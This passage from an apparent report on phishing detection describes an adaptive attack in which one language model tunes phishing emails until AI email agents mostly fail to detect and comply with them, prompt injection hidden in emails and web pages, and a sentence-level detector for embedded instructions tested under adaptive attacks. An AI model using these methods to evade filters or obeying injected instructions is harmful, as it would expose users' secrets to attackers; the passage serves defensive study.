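Tan and colleagues then adapted the phishing to each agent. One language model wrote emails from a set of general instructions, and another revised those instructions after seeing how the agent had responded. The model that made the revisions also judged the resulting emails, and the procedure rejected any instructions that produced implausible emails or tried to override the agent's own instructions. The procedure kept a revision only if it raised this score:

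*J* = 0.5(1 − *D*) + 0.3*C* + 0.2(1 − *F*₁)

*D* is the share of phishing emails that the agent detects, *C* is the share it complies with, and *F*₁ is the F1-score on phishing and legitimate emails together. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.95 for the agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus. Since each term has a maximum, a score of 0.95 means that the agent detected at most 10% of the phishing emails and complied with at least 83% of them. The scores of the agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little.

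The emails also worked on agents that were not used in the search. Of nine such agents, four detected less than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

The detection figures make some agents look worse than they are. The study counts an email as detected only if the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from it, so a cautious reply that gives nothing away counts as a miss. This may be why the agents built on GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often failed to detect phishing but complied less often. Compliance is the better measure of harm. The experiment simulated the agents' actions, so no agent sent real secrets.

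These results are the clearest sign that a perfect score on old phishing emails is little evidence of a language model's robustness. The attack used no misspellings, strange characters or hidden commands, so the usual squeezers have nothing to remove.

### Text that acts as an instruction

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model receives the operator's instructions and the email together as text, and it may follow an instruction the sender put in the email. Researchers call this prompt injection.

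In the December 2025 study, adding such instructions to the 189 rewritten emails did not generally help the attacker. Across six kinds of instruction, the attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time against GPT-4o and 2.9% against Claude Sonnet 4, less often than rewriting alone. The instructions may have made the emails look more suspicious. Against Grok-3, however, the attacks' success rate rose from 0% to 1.6%.

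In a separate test, the researchers added one kind of instruction to 1,000 original phishing emails, and Grok-3 labelled 12.3% of them safe. But the researchers had not limited the test to emails that were caught before the instruction was added, so the instruction may not have caused all of these errors.

More elaborate attacks may work better. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art language models for detecting phishing websites were vulnerable, both in controlled tests and on real phishing sites. A page can contain text that visitors never notice but the model still processes. This evidence comes from websites, but attackers can hide text in emails in the same way.

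### Training a detector of embedded instructions

One defence is to remove malicious instructions before the language model receives the text. The August 2026 paper *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* describes a small classifier that checks each sentence. It uses the sentence's own embedding and a second vector that measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of the whole text:

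*φ*(*q*, *s*) − *φ*(*q*, *s* without the sentence)

Here *φ* is the embedding, *q* is the user's request and *s* is the incoming text. An order to transfer money should stand out if the user asked only for a summary.

The researchers compared two forms of adversarial training. The first shifts the vectors of malicious sentences one step in the direction that raises the loss. The second has a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences in seven styles. A parameter *α* sets the weight of the altered examples in the loss:

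*L* = *α* · *L*(adversarial) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(original)

They tested the detector on two benchmarks in which AI agents do office tasks, such as banking and booking travel. The static attack used malicious text that was fixed in advance. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the text over six rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. The table shows the share of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o-mini completed when not under attack, and the success rate of the adaptive attack against them.

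| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Detector, ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Shifted vectors, *α* = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, *α* = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Shifted vectors, *α* = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
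| Paraphrases, *α* = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The static attack never succeeded on AgentDojo, even against the detector with ordinary training, so adversarial training showed a benefit only under the adaptive attack. But with *α* at 0.05, agents on the harder AgentDyn benchmark completed almost none of their tasks. The detector was deleting nearly everything, which would by itself stop most attacks.

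The two training methods gave similar results, which is surprising given how little adversarial training on embeddings helped in tests by Sajad and by Chai and colleagues. The results probably differ because their methods shifted the embeddings of individual words or word pieces, while this one shifts the vector for a whole sentence. A paraphrase can replace every word yet move the sentence's vector only a short distance.

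The result may not carry over to phishing, because these attacks tried to make an agent do something unrelated to the user's request. If a user asks an agent to answer their email, a phishing email's request for information fits the task, and the second vector may reveal nothing unusual.

### Which squeezers still help?

Removing text that the recipient can't see is more useful when a language model reads the email. Hidden text could already dilute the suspicious words, and now it can also carry instructions to the model. Extracting the words from a picture of the displayed email removes most of the hidden text. The sender then has to put the instructions where the recipient might notice them, but that risk doesn't deter the sender if only an agent reads the email.

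Mapping homoglyphs also remains useful, because a filter still has to compare brand names and domains exactly. Replacing every link with the word "link", as some cleaning programs do, does more harm if the language model is the only component that checks where links lead.

Spelling correction does nothing against a fluent rewrite, and neither does merging synonyms if the sentences have changed. A language model may not need spelling correction to handle minor damage. In the December 2025 study, old mail systems had garbled five of the emails, and the models labelled these correctly in 42 of 45 attempts. Smaller models may still benefit from it, since LLaMA 3.2 did much worse on misspelled phishing than a tiny network trained on such emails.

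The best-suited squeezer for an email that has been rewritten to evade detection is one that rewrites it again. Chai and colleagues' method, which averages a detector's scores over several rewrites of a text, worked against rephrased tweets. It could also help against a phishing email whose exact wording the sender has tuned to get past one filter. It would do little against a calm, plausible request to update an account, because the rewrites would be calm and plausible too.
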